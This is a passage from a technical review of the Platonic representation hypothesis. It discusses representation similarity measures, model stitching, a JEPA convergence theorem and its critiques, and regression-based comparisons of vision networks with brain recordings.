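A successful swap shows that the recipient's later layers can use the donor's vector, which no similarity score can establish. If two networks have a high CKA only because they share one dominant feature, a swap that depends on a weaker feature can still fail. Swaps also provide causal evidence, because researchers change one vector and observe how the answer changes.

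But a swap tests only the information that the recipient uses for the task. In "Plato's Key", a rotation between 256 principal components of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. The remaining directions could differ considerably without much effect on the result. A similarity score also covers structure that the task doesn't use, although CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. The score requires no fitting, so a badly chosen map or too few training pairs can't lower it, though they can make a transfer fail.

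*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows that the agreement between two networks' tables of similarities can bound the error of a stitched network. Strong agreement therefore limits this error, but weak agreement does not imply that stitching will fail. In the toy example, a linear map fits perfectly even though CKA is at the level of chance.

### A theorem about shared training pairs

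Balestriero and LeCun also offer a reason to expect a rotation. Their October 2026 paper concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn by giving similar vectors to two related inputs, called a positive pair. A second part of the training objective prevents the network from giving every input the same vector. The theorem considers networks trained separately on different modalities, such as images and text, and makes these assumptions:

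1. The world has a finite number of states, and each modality shows every state without losing information.
2. Positive pairs connect the same states, equally often, in every modality.
3. Training finds the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from a rotation.

If we label each input by the state it shows, the training problems for images and text become the same problem. If the solution to that problem is unique up to a rotation, the image and text solutions must be the same up to a rotation. For one class of objectives, the solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of a graph in which positive pairs link the states. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this solution is unique up to a rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next. They don't prove uniqueness for the objective used in their experiments, and they acknowledge that no experiment meets all the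 conditions.

The assumption about pairs matters most in practice. Balestriero and LeCun call two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph, good views. Bad views are two altered copies of one observation, such as a caption with different words masked in each copy. Bad views share incidental details like wording, so a network may use some of its dimensions to represent those details, and no rotation can match those dimensions to another modality. Balestriero and LeCun treat ordinary language-model training as bad-view learning because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

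Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that good views in this sense can undermine the uniqueness assumption. If both members of every pair show exactly the same state, training never links different states, so it doesn't determine how they are arranged. For example, if two networks each have a single feature, one could give 1 to both animals in the four toy pictures and −1 to both vehicles, while the other gives 1 to the small things and −1 to the large ones. Each network gives all captions of the same picture the same value, so both solve the training problem perfectly. But the two features are uncorrelated, so no rotation can align them.

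The formal theorem avoids this problem if positive pairs also connect different but related states, which its definitions allow. But Balestriero and LeCun introduce good views as two observations of one scene, and captions omit much of what a picture shows, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the experimental results. They also note that training on a finite sample relies on the network's biases. Those biases, together with similar captions for different scenes, may provide the connections between different states that the idealised argument lacks.

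The experiments are still evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, a good-view text network had a mutual kNN of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. A network trained to predict the next token reached 0.111 after 900 million, or 42 times as many. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the next-token network used only about 14 times as much text. Li points out that the comparison uses a single checkpoint and that the two methods define a sample differently.

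The figure of 42 is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. A smaller next-token network scored 0.071 after 21.6 million samples, so using a larger network and about 42 times as much data raised the score by 0.04. At that rate, a difference of 0.01 in the score corresponds to about 2.5 times as many samples. Three runs of a similar good-view network differed by up to 0.02, with scores from 0.095 to 0.115. The comparison at equal sample sizes is more reliable, with scores of 0.184 and 0.111 after 900 million samples.

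Much of the advantage of good views depends on the training texts. For each web image, the good-view network learned from the original description and two captions written by an image-captioning model that uses CLIP's image encoder. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with paraphrases by a text-only model, the score on the Wikipedia pairs fell from 0.107 to 0.060, close to the 0.055 for bad views of the original descriptions. With only the two machine-written captions, good views scored 0.096 and bad views 0.092. The large gap on this benchmark therefore appears when the training data combine web descriptions with captions derived from the images.

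Balestriero and LeCun report these scores as uncalibrated mutual kNN, maximised over pairs of layers, alongside the chance level of 0.01. Calibration would probably change little, since the best of several hundred unrelated layer pairs would score only about 0.013. Searching over layers also favours deep language models because they have more layers to choose from, yet the good-view network scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B (0.184 compared with 0.154). Its debiased CKA was also higher (0.507 compared with 0.418). In a separate test on Flickr, an untrained text network scored 0.010, the chance level. These results don't address Koepke and colleagues' objection that comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 items measures only coarse agreement.

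The error that remains after the best rotation tests the theorem more directly. Between DINOv2 and a good-view network trained on Flickr captions, with 32 whitened dimensions each, the squared error was 33.5. Balestriero and LeCun compare this with 64 for uncorrelated vectors, but they chose the rotation on the same 2,014 images they used to measure the error, which would lower the chance level to about 57. The best rotation therefore removes roughly 40% of the chance error, compared with all of it in the theorem's ideal case.

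Balestriero and LeCun also tried Schnaus and colleagues' method, which uses no matched pairs and so avoids overfitting to them. On COCO, an average of 1.8% of candidates were closer than the true match for the good-view network, 2.6% for the bad-view one, and 28.7% for the next-token one. The small gap between the first two, both JEPAs, suggests that the training objective mattered more on this task than whether the views were good. They report that an independent audit shuffled each text feature separately across the captions, which keeps each feature's values but destroys the geometry, and that the result fell to chance.

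### Predicting the brain from a network

Neuroscientists have long used regression to compare networks with brains. The benchmark Brain-Score measures how well a network's activations predict the responses of recorded neurons to the same pictures. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes a procedure in which the regression first reduces the activations to 25 combinations of features. Researchers fit the regression on 90% of the pictures, test it on the rest, and repeat this ten times. They also correlate one half of each neuron's repeated responses with the other half to estimate how much of its activity any model could predict.

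Testing on new pictures prevents the kind of chance fit that gave an R² of 0.75. Wide networks could still have an advantage because they have more features to choose from. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports a modest relation between the number of features and the score for the visual area V4 (correlation 0.46), but none for the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

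A high score may still fail to identify a brain-like model, as Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024), which *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites. One reason is that regression selects the directions that help to predict neurons and ignores the rest. A network that shares 50 directions with the brain can therefore score as well as a very different network that shares the same 50 and has 1,000 others with no counterpart in the brain.

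One network's score can also vary widely without any change in what the network does. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for changing a network's weights while keeping its function fixed. Applying it to the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard moved the model's IT score between 0.618 and 0.719. That range of about 0.10 is wider than the 0.075 spread across the trained models in the comparison. The benchmark covers 3,200 pictures and 168 recording sites, and part of the range was specific to the data used to guide the weight changes. On pictures and sites not used to guide the changes, the range was 0.039. That is still about half the spread across models, so small differences on the leaderboard are poor evidence about which network works most like the brain.

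Scores for predicting neurons from vision networks have also failed to rise as the Platonic hypothesis would predict. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) reports that networks account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and that vision scores have barely changed in ten years. It cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks above roughly 70% accuracy on image classification predict these neurons less well, and a study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which more data keeps improving the match with human behaviour but not with neurons. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains are not converging. Because regression is a generous test, a plateau well below full prediction is stronger evidence against convergence than a high score would be for it.

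Regression in the opposite direction can reveal what a network represents that the brain does not. Mineault describes a 2026 study in which Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict network features from neurons than neurons from network features. He infers that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. Few recording sites and noisy responses would also make network features harder to predict, so the comparison is fair only if both directions use the same number of predictors with the same amount of noise. Muzellec and Kar also found that neurons better predict the features of networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Noise does not easily explain this difference.

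Chen and Bonner had found that brains and networks share a small number of universal dimensions. Mineault thinks the two results are compatible, because Chen and Bonner's method mainly detects directions with high variance. Networks can share a few high-variance dimensions with the brain and also have many lower-variance dimensions of their own.
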